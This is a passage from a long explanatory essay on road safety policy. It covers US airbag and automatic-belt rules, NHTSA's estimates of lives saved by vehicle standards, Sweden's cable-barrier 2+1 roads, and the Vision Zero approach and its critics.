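Coleman had concluded that the devices were affordable and technically sound, but he suspended the rule because he expected the public to resist it, as they had recently resisted the interlock.

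NHTSA cancelled the rule in 1981 because of a choice the car makers had made. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 the makers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and people could easily detach most of these belts for good. NHTSA reasoned that many would, so the rule would cost about 1 billion dollars for little benefit.

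The insurer State Farm sued. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags, an option it had not discussed at all. Five justices also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because people who forget to buckle a manual belt are unprotected, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone disconnects it. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for a better explanation but did not order it to require airbags.

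According to a Justice Department brief, Dole's 1984 rule came after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. Under the rule, car makers would not have to provide automatic protection if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. The companies lobbied for belt laws, but too few states passed laws that met the conditions, so Americans got both belt laws and automatic protection. Car makers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags, but in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

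The choice also limited lawsuits. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a driver could not sue Honda for leaving an airbag out of a 1987 car, because the rule had deliberately allowed a mix of devices.

The government took 20 years from its first proposal to get automatic protection into every new car. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that this protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year once all cars had it. At that rate, each model year without it would eventually have led to about 12,000 more deaths. The estimate was probably several times too high. NHTSA later credited frontal airbags with saving about 43,000 lives in total up to 2012, fewer than the 1977 estimate implied for four years, though by then most people wore belts, so airbags had fewer deaths left to prevent. Even a quarter of the estimate would mean 3,000 deaths for each model year of delay.

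### The people early airbags killed

Early airbags also killed people, many of them children. Because few Americans wore belts when NHTSA wrote the rule, the test required the car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at 30 miles per hour. To do that, an airbag had to inflate so fast that it could break the neck of someone very close to it, such as a baby in a rear-facing seat, a child thrown forward by braking or a short driver sitting near the wheel. This could happen even in a minor collision that they would otherwise have survived.

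NHTSA eventually attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. The government had required airbags so that safety would not depend on belts, but more than 80 per cent of those killed were unbelted or improperly restrained.

Officials first added warning labels and told parents to put children in the back. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test, so that makers could fit less forceful airbags, and let some people at special risk have an off switch. Congress ordered a more lasting remedy in 1998. The new rule, phased in between 2003 and 2006, requires cars to pass tests with dummies representing babies, small children and a small woman as well as an average man. Many cars now sense who is in the seat and switch the airbag off or inflate it more gently. Nearly 90 per cent of the airbag deaths that NHTSA counted were in vehicles built before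 1998.

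## How many deaths have safer cars and roads prevented?

NHTSA estimates that its vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths in the United States between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the safety features cost roughly 1 trillion dollars over those years. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* puts American road deaths in 2019 at 36,355, so NHTSA's estimate implies that the number would have more than doubled without the standards.

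The standards cost about $1.2 million for each death prevented, without counting the 49 million injuries that NHTSA says they also prevented. Nobody can identify the 860,000 people whose deaths were prevented, so the estimate depends on how NHTSA calculates the number who would have died without the standards.

### Counting deaths that did not happen

An earlier version of the estimate put the lives saved from 1960 to 2012 at 613,501. Charles Kahane, who evaluated safety standards for NHTSA until he retired, describes the three-part calculation behind it in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*.

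The first is how much each technology reduces the risk of death. NHTSA usually compares vehicles built just before and just after a model received the technology. For seat belts, analysts can also use double-pair comparison, which Leonard Evans, a physicist at General Motors, devised. Suppose 100 drivers died for every 100 front-seat passengers in crashes where neither wore a belt, and 55 drivers died for every 100 passengers in crashes where only the driver wore one. The passengers were unbelted in both groups, so their deaths indicate how severe the crashes were, and the belt reduced the driver's risk by 45 per cent.

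The second part is how many people had the technology. NHTSA keeps a record of every fatal crash, including the vehicle's age and whether the victims wore belts. If a technology prevents a share *e* of deaths, and *D* people who had it died, then it saved about *D* × *e*/(1 − *e*) others. For example, if belts halve the risk of death in some type of crash and 100 belted people died, belts saved about 100 others. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the people who were saved.

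The third part is a model of what would have happened without the technologies. Kahane removes them one at a time, starting with the newest. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in head-on collisions in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns.

1. Airbags reduce the risk for belted drivers in these crashes by 25.3 per cent, so without them 381/0.747, or 510, would have died.
2. Belts reduce it by 42 per cent, so without them as well the number rises to 879.
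3. The steering columns reduce it by 12.1 per cent, so with rigid columns it reaches 1,000.

Together the three technologies saved 619 of 1,000 drivers. Adding their percentages gives 79 per cent, which is too high because an airbag cannot save someone the belt has already saved.

Kahane applied this method to every recorded death. In 2012, 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks, and he estimates that 49,214 would have died in vehicles with 1960 technology and no belt use. That is 56 per cent fewer deaths for the same driving on the same roads. But Kahane acknowledges that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of them. He also includes only technologies with a statistically significant effect, which tends to favour estimates that chance has pushed upwards. The estimate comes from NHTSA, which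 is evaluating its own rules.

Crediting all 860,000 prevented deaths to standards is also an overstatement. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024; FMVSS are the federal safety standards) attributes 37 per cent of the monetary value of the benefits to features that car makers fitted voluntarily. If the same split applies to deaths, the rules prevented about 540,000 of them. Some makers probably fitted features early because they expected a rule, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

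### Who gets the credit for a seat belt?

Kahane's estimates for 1960 to 2012 show how much depended on the people in the car.

| Technology | Lives saved | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 330,000 | Fasten them, except for automatic belts |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 80,000 | Nothing |
| Frontal airbags | 43,000 | Nothing |
| Stronger door locks | 42,000 | Nothing |
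| Safer instrument panels and interior padding | 34,000 | Nothing |
| Side-impact protection | 32,000 | Nothing |
| Better brakes | 18,000 | Brake as usual |
| Child seats | 10,000 | Fit the seat and strap the child in |
| Stability control | 6,000 | Nothing |
| Other | 18,000 | Mostly nothing |

Energy-absorbing steering columns replaced the kind of rigid shaft that injured Erling Larsen. They have saved nearly twice as many people as airbags, partly because they have been in cars much longer.

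Seat belts account for more than half the total, although most people didn't wear them for years. Vehicle technology saved about 4,000 lives a year from 1978 to 1983, when belt use was falling. The number then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, as states passed belt laws. Airbags were still rare, so most of the increase came from people using equipment their cars already had. The increase depended on both the belts and the laws, so any division of the 330,000 lives between design and behaviour is arbitrary.

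The number of lives that belts save also depends on what else is in the car. For 2012, NHTSA's official estimate was 12,174, while Kahane's was 15,485. NHTSA estimated how many more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt but the cars had stayed the same, whereas Kahane removed newer technologies before belts. In the example above, belts save 369 drivers in Kahane's order. If the cars had airbags but no belts, deaths would rise from 381 to about 657, so the estimate for belts would be only about 276.

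### A cable between the lanes

In the 1990s, almost 100 people a year died on about 3,600 kilometres of Swedish road that was 13 metres wide, with one lane in each direction and broad shoulders. Many were killed in head-on collisions. According to *Road safety measures on Swedish roads* (Löfqvist, 2019), only 10 to 15 per cent of Sweden's head-on crashes happen during overtaking. In most of the others, a driver strays over the centre line for some other reason, so teaching people to overtake carefully would not have addressed most head-on crashes.

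From 1998 the Swedish road administration converted many of these roads to a three-lane layout called 2+1. The middle lane switches direction every kilometre or two so that drivers on each side get a turn to overtake, and a cable barrier separates the two directions. The planners expected deaths and severe injuries to fall by at least 20 per cent, and perhaps by 50 per cent, but they met harsh criticism from the public and from within the administration.

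Drivers often hit the cable. *2+1 Roads with Cable Barriers*, by Berdica, Bergh and Carlsson, reports 0.59 hits per million axle-pair kilometres on the first 25 roads (for an ordinary car, an axle-pair kilometre is one kilometre driven). One 32-kilometre stretch had 300 hits in about five years, or one every six days. About half of them happened between December and March, when the road carried only about a quarter of its yearly traffic. On the nine roads with complete records, the crash rate was about 45 per cent higher than on comparable roads without a barrier.

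Yet by July 2003 only two people had died on the 25 roads, compared with the 28 deaths that the administration's model predicted for ordinary roads with the same traffic. Deaths and severe injuries together came to 54, against a predicted 111. The number of people injured at all was close to the prediction, at 346 against 369.

A car that drifts into a cable barrier at 90 km/h and an angle of 15 degrees is moving sideways at only about 23 km/h. If the cable deflects by a metre, the car's average sideways deceleration is about twice gravity. When two identical cars collide head-on at 90 km/h each, both stop, and even if each front crumples by a metre, the average deceleration is about 32 times gravity. *Rural Road Design According to the Safe System Approach* (Stigson, Kullgren and Andersson, 2022) reports that wire-rope barriers can keep a car's deceleration below five times gravity even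 at angles up to 45 degrees.

Two deaths against 28 is a reduction of 93 per cent, but Berdica and colleagues expected a long-run reduction of only 65 to 75 per cent. The model assumed roads without any roadside improvements, whereas the real roads were already somewhat better than that before the conversion. Later evaluations with more data put the reduction in deaths at 77 per cent (Vadeby, in *Results*), 79 per cent (Stigson and colleagues) and 80 per cent (Löfqvist). All three draw on much the same Swedish roads, so they do not independently confirm each other.

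Löfqvist estimates that the 2,900 kilometres converted by 2016 prevent about 50 deaths a year. At his construction prices of roughly 300,000 to 500,000 pounds per kilometre, the programme cost 0.9 to 1.4 billion pounds. If the roads last 20 years, that is roughly 1 million pounds for each death prevented, excluding cable repairs. Löfqvist also reports that motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury is 40 to 50 per cent lower on 2+1 roads with cables, although motorcycle groups have criticised road barriers as designed for cars.

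### Separating the barrier from trends and luck

Evaluators subtract the crash trend on similar roads that have not been rebuilt, because a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute any general fall in crashes to the barrier.

Regression to the mean is harder to deal with. It can make rebuilding a road look more effective than it was, just as it does with speed cameras installed after a bad year. Evaluators can estimate a road's long-run risk as a weighted average of its own record and the normal rate for roads of its type. Suppose a road had 10 crashes in a year, the norm is 5, and the two are weighted equally. The expected number without rebuilding is then 7.5, so if 5 crashes follow in the year after rebuilding, the change has reduced crashes by a third, not by half.

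Vadeby and Björketun (2016), in *Säker framkomlighet* (*Safe accessibility*), made both corrections for 15 narrower Swedish roads converted to 2+1 with a barrier. Deaths and serious injuries between junctions fell from 70 to 8. Traffic also fell, so the drop per kilometre driven was smaller, at 80 per cent. The same rate fell by 29 per cent on state rural roads generally, and allowing for this reduces the effect to 71.5 per cent. Correcting for regression to the mean reduces it only to 71.4 per cent, because the roads' earlier record was close to the norm.

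The second period had only eight victims, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 50 to 92 per cent. Including junctions reduces the fall to 62 per cent if one junction crash that severely injured six people is left out, and to 44 per cent if it is counted. Vadeby and Björketun give the 62 per cent figure in their summary, but being extreme is not enough reason to exclude a crash.

Road builders also cleared obstacles from the roadside and laid new surfaces, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement. iRAP's *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, a case study from a road safety charity, reproduces results from a 2009 evaluation that included 2+1 roads with only paint between the directions. At a speed limit of 90 km/h, the rate of deaths and serious injuries was 31 per cent below normal on these painted roads and 63 per cent below normal on ordinary roads with a 2+1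 layout and a barrier. The new layout seems to help by itself, but the barrier roughly doubles the benefit.

### Roundabouts and stability control

At a crossroads, one driver's mistake can send a car into the side of another at full speed. A roundabout makes cars slow down and meet at a shallow angle. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017), a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that converting junctions to roundabouts reduced fatal accidents by about 65 per cent and injury accidents by about 40 per cent. The effect on accidents that only damaged vehicles was unclear. *Safety effects of roundabout conversions in Carmel, Indiana, the Roundabout City* found 47 per cent fewer injury crashes than expected from control junctions.

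Trafikverket accepts that traffic lights would be better for minimizing the number of accidents, but it increasingly builds roundabouts because the accidents there are less serious. However, Stigson and colleagues cite studies in which roundabouts led to more injuries among cyclists, so the average figures do not justify a roundabout on every busy cycling route.

Electronic stability control can prevent a crash when a car starts to slide by braking individual wheels, and sometimes cutting engine power, to keep the car on course. A 2010 study by Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the system reduced a vehicle's risk of a fatal crash by about a third, and of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half.

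Kahane estimates that the system saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of American cars and light trucks had it. That is about 6 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have happened, close to the 7 per cent (a third of a fifth) that Farmer's result implies. If it works equally well in the remaining vehicles, it could save about 6,000 lives a year once they all have it.

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that NHTSA found they prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths.

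### Do protected drivers take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer will drive faster or less carefully, a response now called risk compensation. Engineering studies at the time implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the new safety devices. If so, a 20 per cent rise in crashes would cancel the whole benefit. Peltzman concluded that drivers had more or less cancelled it. He found that the devices saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

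The objection is serious for NHTSA's estimate. Double-pair comparison measures only who survived crashes that happened, so it cannot detect additional crashes caused by bolder driving. Kahane assumes that people would have driven the same way without the technologies.

Other evidence suggests that the assumption is roughly right for belts. In a 2003 study of American belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant sign that belt use made drivers more dangerous, but they also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA claimed. One likely reason is that people who buckle up only because of a law differ from those who already did. Pedestrian deaths also fell by almost half between 1975 and 2009, while belts and airbags were spreading, which is the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Americans may have walked less, though, so this is weaker evidence.

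Swedish drivers responded to the cable barriers by driving slightly faster. Vadeby reports that average car speeds rose by about 2 km/h on 2+1 roads with a 90 km/h limit. By a common rule of thumb, deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed, so this would raise deaths by about 9 per cent. The fall of nearly 80 per cent already includes this effect.

Antilock brakes are the strongest evidence for Peltzman's view. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as identical cabs without them, and observers found that the drivers with antilock brakes drove less cautiously. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working on any wet day, but they notice no effect from an airbag or a roadside barrier until a crash. People probably compensate more for protection that they can feel, which would explain why compensation is strong for some devices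 and hard to find for others. Peltzman's claim that compensation completely cancels the benefits of all these devices does not fit the evidence.

### The people outside the car

Kahane credits vehicle technology with saving 27,621 lives in 2012, but only 103 of those were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In the period NHTSA's estimate covers, no American standard tested how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian. Meanwhile, buyers moved to larger vehicles. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2023 that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45 per cent more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low cars with sloping fronts.

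Kahane leaves out the effects of changes in the mix of vehicles, so his total of lives saved does not subtract people killed by the shift to larger ones. Subtracting them would not lower it by much. The economist Justin Tyndall estimated in 2021 that about 1,100 fewer pedestrians would have died over roughly two decades if the additional sport utility vehicles had been cars. Kahane estimates that more than 25,000 lives were saved in each year of that period from 2002 onwards. Larger vehicles also endanger people in smaller cars, whom Tyndall's figure does not include.

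The objection matters more for fairness than for the total. People who buy a car get nearly all the protection the standards require, while pedestrians, who did not choose the vehicle that hits them, get almost none. Pedestrians were 18 per cent of Americans killed on the roads in 2024, about 7,000 people.

### Did America put too much faith in the car?

Evans, who devised double-pair comparison, thought American policy had gone badly wrong. In his book *Traffic Safety* (2004), he pointed out that road deaths fell by 16 per cent in the United States between 1979 and 2002, but by about half in Britain, Canada and Australia. He blamed a preoccupation with vehicles, particularly airbags, which had distracted officials from belt use, drink-driving and speed.

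Evans had spent his career at General Motors, which had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but his comparison uses official counts of deaths. Canada is the most telling case. Canadians drive much the same cars as Americans, so differences in vehicle design cannot explain much of the gap, and the cause is probably something else that the United States did or failed to do. Late belt laws are a good candidate. Victoria passed its law in 1970, and no American state had one for adults until 1984. Kahane's figures support Evans, since the lives saved by vehicle technology more than doubled within four years of the first state laws. Passing those laws a decade earlier might have saved several thousand people a year.

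But the comparison does not show that the vehicle standards failed. Cars became safer in the other three countries too, and a country can neglect drivers' behaviour while its cars improve. Comparing whole countries is also a crude way to judge one policy, because they differ in fuel prices, city layouts and the age at which people start to drive. Evans's criticism is strongest when it concerns what the United States left undone. His remedies were mainly laws and policing, so even if he was right, that would not be a reason to go back to relying on driving lessons.

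## What did Vision Zero change, and what followed?

Evans complained that American officials had concentrated on one part of the road system. Seven years before his book came out, Sweden had tried to make somebody responsible for the whole system.

In January 1995 Ines Uusmann, the infrastructure minister, visited Sweden's road administration and asked what its long-term target for road deaths should be. Claes Tingvall, the administration's new director of traffic safety, recalls in *Vision Zero* that he answered "zero" and the room went quiet. Swedish transport policy at the time weighed deaths against faster journeys and economic gains. That evening his director general told him he would not last long in the job if he talked about zero. But Uusmann, who knew about workplace safety, liked the answer. Tingvall had compared roads to a workplace, where an employer may not risk employees' lives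 to make the business more efficient.

The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero in October 1997, with every party in favour. The goal is that eventually nobody will die or be seriously injured in road traffic, where a serious injury is one that does lasting damage to health. Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* explains that the main problem is that accidents kill or permanently injure people, rather than that they happen.

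### Who has to act

Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, set out the policy's rule about responsibility in three steps:

1. The system designers, such as road agencies and car makers, have the final responsibility for how the road system is built, run and used, and therefore for how safe it is.
2. Road users have to follow the rules that the designers set.
3. If users break the rules because they do not know them, accept them or have the ability to follow them, or if people get hurt anyway, the designers have to do something more to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

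Traffic law in most countries, by contrast, tells road users to behave in a way that avoids accidents, so whenever there is a crash, at least one person involved has by definition broken the law. For instance, an international convention on road traffic requires drivers to be able to stop short of any foreseeable obstruction. Tingvall thinks nobody can obey this rule, especially since drivers must also avoid holding up traffic.

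The controversial part was the designers' duty to act again when drivers ignored the rules. The sentence containing it was in the draft proposal on some days and missing on others. Under this duty, a road agency that knows most drivers ignore a speed limit sign can't just blame them. It has to narrow the road, install a camera or find some other remedy.

A crash near Stockholm shows what the duty meant in practice. A car that had probably skidded on a film of water hit the concrete base of a lamp post, killing five young people. Nobody could blame the road administration for the deaths, but Tingvall argued that it should not put an identical base back in the same place. The regional director objected that leaving it out would amount to admitting guilt and be traumatic for the staff, but the administration did not replace it.

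The regional director was thinking about backward-looking responsibility, or blame for past harm, while Tingvall was thinking about forward-looking responsibility, the duty of anyone who can prevent the next death to do so.

Duties to prevent harm do not have to add up to 100 per cent, even though blame can be divided into shares, as American juries do when they reduce an injured driver's damages. If a drunk driver hits a concrete post, a court can punish the driver in full, and the road agency can still have a full duty to remove the post. Removing it does not make drunk driving any more acceptable. Tingvall even wanted to give road users an extra duty to make strong demands on the designers.

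The designers' duty has little legal force, however. Two government inquiries proposed binding rules for them, but hardly any of the proposals reached parliament. Matts-Åke Belin, who had been secretary to both inquiries, and Per Tillgren studied the attempts made between 1997 and 2009. They found that the consensus of 1997 broke down once the costs became clear, because the road administrators would have to pay for changes that benefited every road user. European Union law binds Sweden on the main international routes. Otherwise the duty rests on a code of ethics, and it is doubtful that a code achieves much by itself. Trailer engineers in a 2005 study thought their responsibility ended with obeying traffic law and building something strong and economical.

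### Speeds that a body can survive

Haddon had already identified energy as the cause of injury. Tingvall and his colleagues turned this into a way of setting speed limits, based on which kinds of collision could happen on a road and how fast cars could go before those collisions became likely to kill. Tingvall and Haworth list the resulting long-term maximum speeds.

| Type of road | Worst likely collision | Maximum speed |
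|---|---|---|
| Streets where cars and pedestrians mix | A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Junctions | A car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h |
| Roads with nothing between the two directions | Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| Roads where neither side-on nor head-on collisions can happen | A car hits a barrier or something else beside the road | 100 km/h or more |

Stopping distances explain the order. If two identical cars collide head-on at 70 km/h and each front crumples by a metre, the average deceleration is about 19 times gravity, roughly what Stapp survived in his harness. At 90 km/h it would be 32 times gravity. The side of a car has far less metal to crumple before the other car reaches the person inside, so the safe speed at a junction is lower. A pedestrian's only protection is what the front of the car provides.

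The figures assume that cars have the best available design and that everyone wears a seat belt. Tingvall adds that drivers must be sober and keep to the speed limit. These conditions are not always met, and he admits that it was difficult to check whether the model held in reality. Older people are more fragile than the average adult, and in Sweden 39 per cent of those who died on the roads in 2025 were 65 or over.

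Injuries depend on the speed at impact, which can be much lower than the speed of travel. One second of full braking cuts speed by about 35 km/h. Tingvall thinks belts and stronger car bodies together have contributed as much. Cars that brake automatically for pedestrians could therefore make some streets safe at speeds above 30 km/h.

Under the old approach, planners decided how many minutes of drivers' time were worth a given number of deaths. Under Vision Zero, the safety of the road determines the speed, so faster travel requires paying for safer roads. On the Swedish roads that engineers converted to 2+1, the choice in principle was between a limit of 70 km/h without a barrier and at least 100 km/h with one. Tingvall thinks many people never accepted this, and still believed they could keep the higher limit and tolerate the deaths.

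Sweden does not fully apply the principle either. Tingvall complains that politicians still set speed limits with time savings in mind, though he considers limits a technical matter, like the maximum load on a bridge. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official Swedish road casualty statistics, records that the most common limits on the roads where people died were 70 and 80 km/h. An 80 km/h limit is too high for an undivided road by the standards in the table.

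### Objections to aiming for zero

Several Swedish local authorities said from the start that the goal was unrealistic. In interviews with 20 local politicians published in 2005, most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic, and a few saw no point in a vision nobody could achieve. Psychologists have found that harder goals generally make people try harder, but that people give up when a goal is too far out of reach.

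The usual reply is that a country only needs to be able to get closer to the goal. Police do not aim for an economically optimal number of murders, and nobody thinks they should stop trying to prevent them because some will always happen. This reply seems right to me about the policy's motive, but when a goal has no date, it is hard to say when anyone has failed. Sweden has dealt with this by adding interim targets, such as no more than 220 road deaths in 2020.

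Cost is a more serious problem. Tingvall and Haworth quote an ethical rule that life and health can never be traded for other benefits. In 1999 the road safety researcher Rune Elvik argued that a government that followed this rule could spend so much on road safety that more people would die of other causes. Part of his argument was that richer people tend to live longer, so expensive regulation causes deaths by making a country poorer. That inference is weak, since nobody knows how much a loss of income in one part of the economy affects death rates. But his argument holds without it, because money a government spends on road barriers is not available for hospitals.

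Defenders of Vision Zero answer that it allows compromises between safety and cost but treats them as temporary and unsatisfactory. This is reasonable, but it means the rule is not literally true. If it were, Sweden would have had to cut the speed limit on every undivided road to 70 km/h in 1997. Another of Tingvall's ethical rules, which an economist could easily accept, is to apply the best-known solution, by which he means the most effective one for the resources available.

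Tingvall's better reply is that safety became cheaper. He says Sweden had to invest 3 billion kronor to prevent one death a year in 1995, but only 300 million five years later. If the investment lasts 20 years, the later figure is 15 million kronor per death prevented, broadly in line with the estimate of about 1 million pounds for 2+1 roads. Economists had expected the cost to rise as deaths became rarer, and he thinks the fall proved them wrong. Engineers had overlooked some cheap safety measures, perhaps because nobody had asked for them, but the cost may not keep falling once the worst roads have been rebuilt.

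Others object that Vision Zero is paternalistic. Beate Elvebakk pointed out in 2015 that a ban on drunk driving leaves drivers free to risk being caught, while an ignition interlock physically prevents the car from starting. Defenders reply that drunk drivers and speeders endanger other people, so stopping them is not paternalism. That argument is good for alcohol and speed but much weaker for seat belts and cycle helmets, which mostly protect the wearer. Defenders of compulsory belts have to accept a little paternalism or argue that the inconvenience is too small to matter.

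The last common objection is that drivers will feel less responsible if somebody else is responsible for safety. In 1999 the Swedish writer Ekelund warned that people would assume that everything the government allowed was safe. Nobody has shown that safety laws make people careless in general, but a narrower version of the worry is plausible. Drivers do seem to drive less carefully when they can feel a safety device working, such as antilock brakes, which offsets some of its benefit. The philosophers Kalle Grill and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist argued in 2012 that the effect depends on the device. An alcohol interlock only checks that a driver is sober and then does nothing for the rest of the trip, whereas a system that constantly monitors for collisions may encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

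### Deaths in Sweden, Norway and the United States

In 2025, 203 people died on Swedish roads, compared with 213 in 2024, according to Trafikanalys. The 2025 figure is the lowest since the Second World War and one fewer than in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Another 1,529 people were seriously injured in 2025. Road deaths per head have fallen by 71 per cent since 2000. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* lists Sweden and Denmark as having the lowest road death rates in the Union, at 20 and 23 deaths per million people.

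The fall of 71 per cent is slightly overstated, because Sweden has systematically left suicides out of the count since 2010. Trafikverket's slides, *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025), list 21 suicides in 2024. Adding a similar number to the 2025 total would reduce the fall to about 68 per cent.

Sweden is also well short of its next target of at most 133 deaths in 2030. Deaths would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year to meet it, but they fell by 5 per cent in 2025. Almost half of the people who died that year were outside a car, lorry or bus, including all nine children. Fourteen of the 25 cyclists who died had not collided with a motor vehicle, so safer cars would not have saved them.

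Road deaths have recently risen in Norway, another early adopter. The road administration's preliminary figures, published in the Indian newspaper Lokmat Times, show 111 deaths in 2025, up from 87 in 2024. *Ulykker på veiene* (Sundby, 2026), a report for the broadcaster NRK, put the number for 2026 at 95 by the beginning of October, the highest in ten years. *Flere dør i trafikken* (Rizvi, 2026) uses figures from Statistics Norway and gives 98 deaths from January to October. At that pace the year would end with nearly 120.

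A country that expects 100 deaths a year will often record 90 or 110 by chance, so the rise in 2025 could have been partly bad luck, though a second bad year makes that less likely. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so 111 deaths is about 20 per million. Norway's death rate in a year that alarmed its transport minister was about the same as Sweden's in its best year on record.

The United States had an estimated 36,640 traffic deaths in 2025, down 6.7 per cent from 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is a little over 100 per million people, about five times the Swedish rate, though Americans also drive more. In the first half of 2026 an estimated 16,750 people died, 2.5 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The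 rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles.

### Why the totals cannot settle it

The American figures show how easy it is to credit a policy with a trend. In January 2022 the federal Transportation Department adopted the Safe System approach, the wider family of policies to which Vision Zero belongs. Road deaths started to fall in the second quarter of that year and had fallen for 15 quarters in a row by the end of 2025. Advocates of the approach could claim credit for this, but in 2025 NHTSA said the decline reflected its work with state and local partners, "especially law enforcement".

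Some of the recent fall in road deaths may be due to policy, but most of it could have happened without any, as a recovery from the rise during the pandemic. Yearly deaths rose from 36,355 in 2019 to 43,230 in 2021. They have since fallen back almost exactly to their 2019 level, which is still well above the 32,744 recorded in 2014.

Sweden's decline is longer and deeper, so the pandemic cannot explain it. But cars became safer everywhere, and most of the fall in deaths that Evans pointed to in Britain, Canada and Australia came before Vision Zero was known in any of those countries. A simple comparison with other countries can also understate the policy's effect, because Swedish officials helped pay for the early crash tests that became Euro NCAP, whose ratings have pushed car makers to build safer cars across Europe.

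Measures that researchers have evaluated separately are better evidence. If Swedes had faced the same risk on the roads in 2025 as in 2000, about 700 would have died, roughly 500 more than did. Löfqvist estimates that the 2+1 roads prevent about 50 deaths a year, a tenth of that difference. Seat belt reminders and roundabouts account for some of the rest, but so do improvements that Sweden would have bought anyway.

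It is unclear whether Sweden would have built the barriers without Vision Zero. Tingvall says that many of the measures could have happened without it. But he also says that nobody in the administration would lead the first 2+1 project, so he had to bring in a retired engineer, and that no regional director would attend the opening. He is not a neutral witness, but the resistance he describes fits the criticism recorded in other accounts. Vision Zero probably led Sweden to build the barriers sooner and on more roads than it otherwise would have, and to that extent it saved lives. Nobody knows how many of the 500 lives were saved because of it.

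### American cities that adopted the name

New York became the first American city to adopt Vision Zero in 2014, and many others followed. Los Angeles adopted it in 2015 and aimed to end road deaths by 2025, but far more people died on its streets in 2023 than in 2015. New York did better at first, but 2021 was its deadliest year since the programme began. Deaths were rising across the country, so neither record proves that the programme failed. To find out, researchers would have to compare these cities with similar ones that did not adopt the policy. But neither record shows the steep falls that Swedish engineers got from rebuilding particular roads.

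One likely reason is that a city can adopt the goal without accepting the duty to redesign its streets. The Swedish rule requires designers to change a street when people get hurt on it, which is expensive, often unpopular with drivers, and harder than ticketing people. According to researcher Do Jun Lee, New York's police confiscated 923 electric bikes in 2017 and issued nearly 1,800 criminal court summonses to their riders, many of them immigrants delivering food, although such bikes had caused few injuries. In Portland, Oregon, community groups that the city consulted opposed higher fines and more police patrols, mainly because they feared racial profiling.

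These critics sometimes blame Vision Zero itself, which seems unfair, because the Swedish policy tells officials to care less about minor offences that hurt nobody. But the policy is vague, which made it easy for Swedish politicians to agree to in 1997 and also makes its name easy to borrow. When a policy sets a goal without saying who must do what by when, local agencies will tend to keep doing what they were already doing under the policy's name.

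### How much education and enforcement remain

The term "Safe System" came about because Vision Zero was hard to sell. Tingvall moved to Australia in 1998 and presented Vision Zero to the head of Victoria's road agency, who hated it. Either Eric Howard, the agency's director of traffic safety, or someone on his staff came up with the milder name for the same thing.

Victoria already had a good road safety record, which Tingvall and Haworth attributed mainly to its measures against speeding and drink-driving, and they did not propose dropping those measures. Their table of speeds works only if people wear seat belts, and they doubted that anyone could build a safe road for people who don't. They wanted cars to guarantee that drivers are belted, sober and within the speed limit, but they expected belt interlocks to have little effect for about five years, so other methods would be needed until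 then. The only strategies they saw as conflicting with Vision Zero were those that rely on road users making fewer errors.

Safe System programmes therefore still try to change what drivers do, often by changing the vehicle. By 2017, 97 per cent of Swedish public transport buses had alcohol interlocks. Tingvall accepts that it would be impractical to make every driver blow into a tube before every trip, and hopes for technology that sober drivers would not notice.

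Enforcement remains an established part of road safety policy. FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026), a notice from a group of European road safety research institutes, lists the European Commission's five priorities for getting closer to zero deaths. They are better enforcement of traffic rules, safer infrastructure, vehicle technology, the safe introduction of new kinds of transport, and research. The list does not include education. In the United States, NHTSA is supporting highly visible policing to stop dangerous drivers under a plan it launched in 2026, and is also paying for ambulance crews to give crash victims blood transfusions before they reach hospital. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, still talks mainly about drivers. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* quotes him on the lives lost to speeding, distraction, impairment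 and unworn seat belts.

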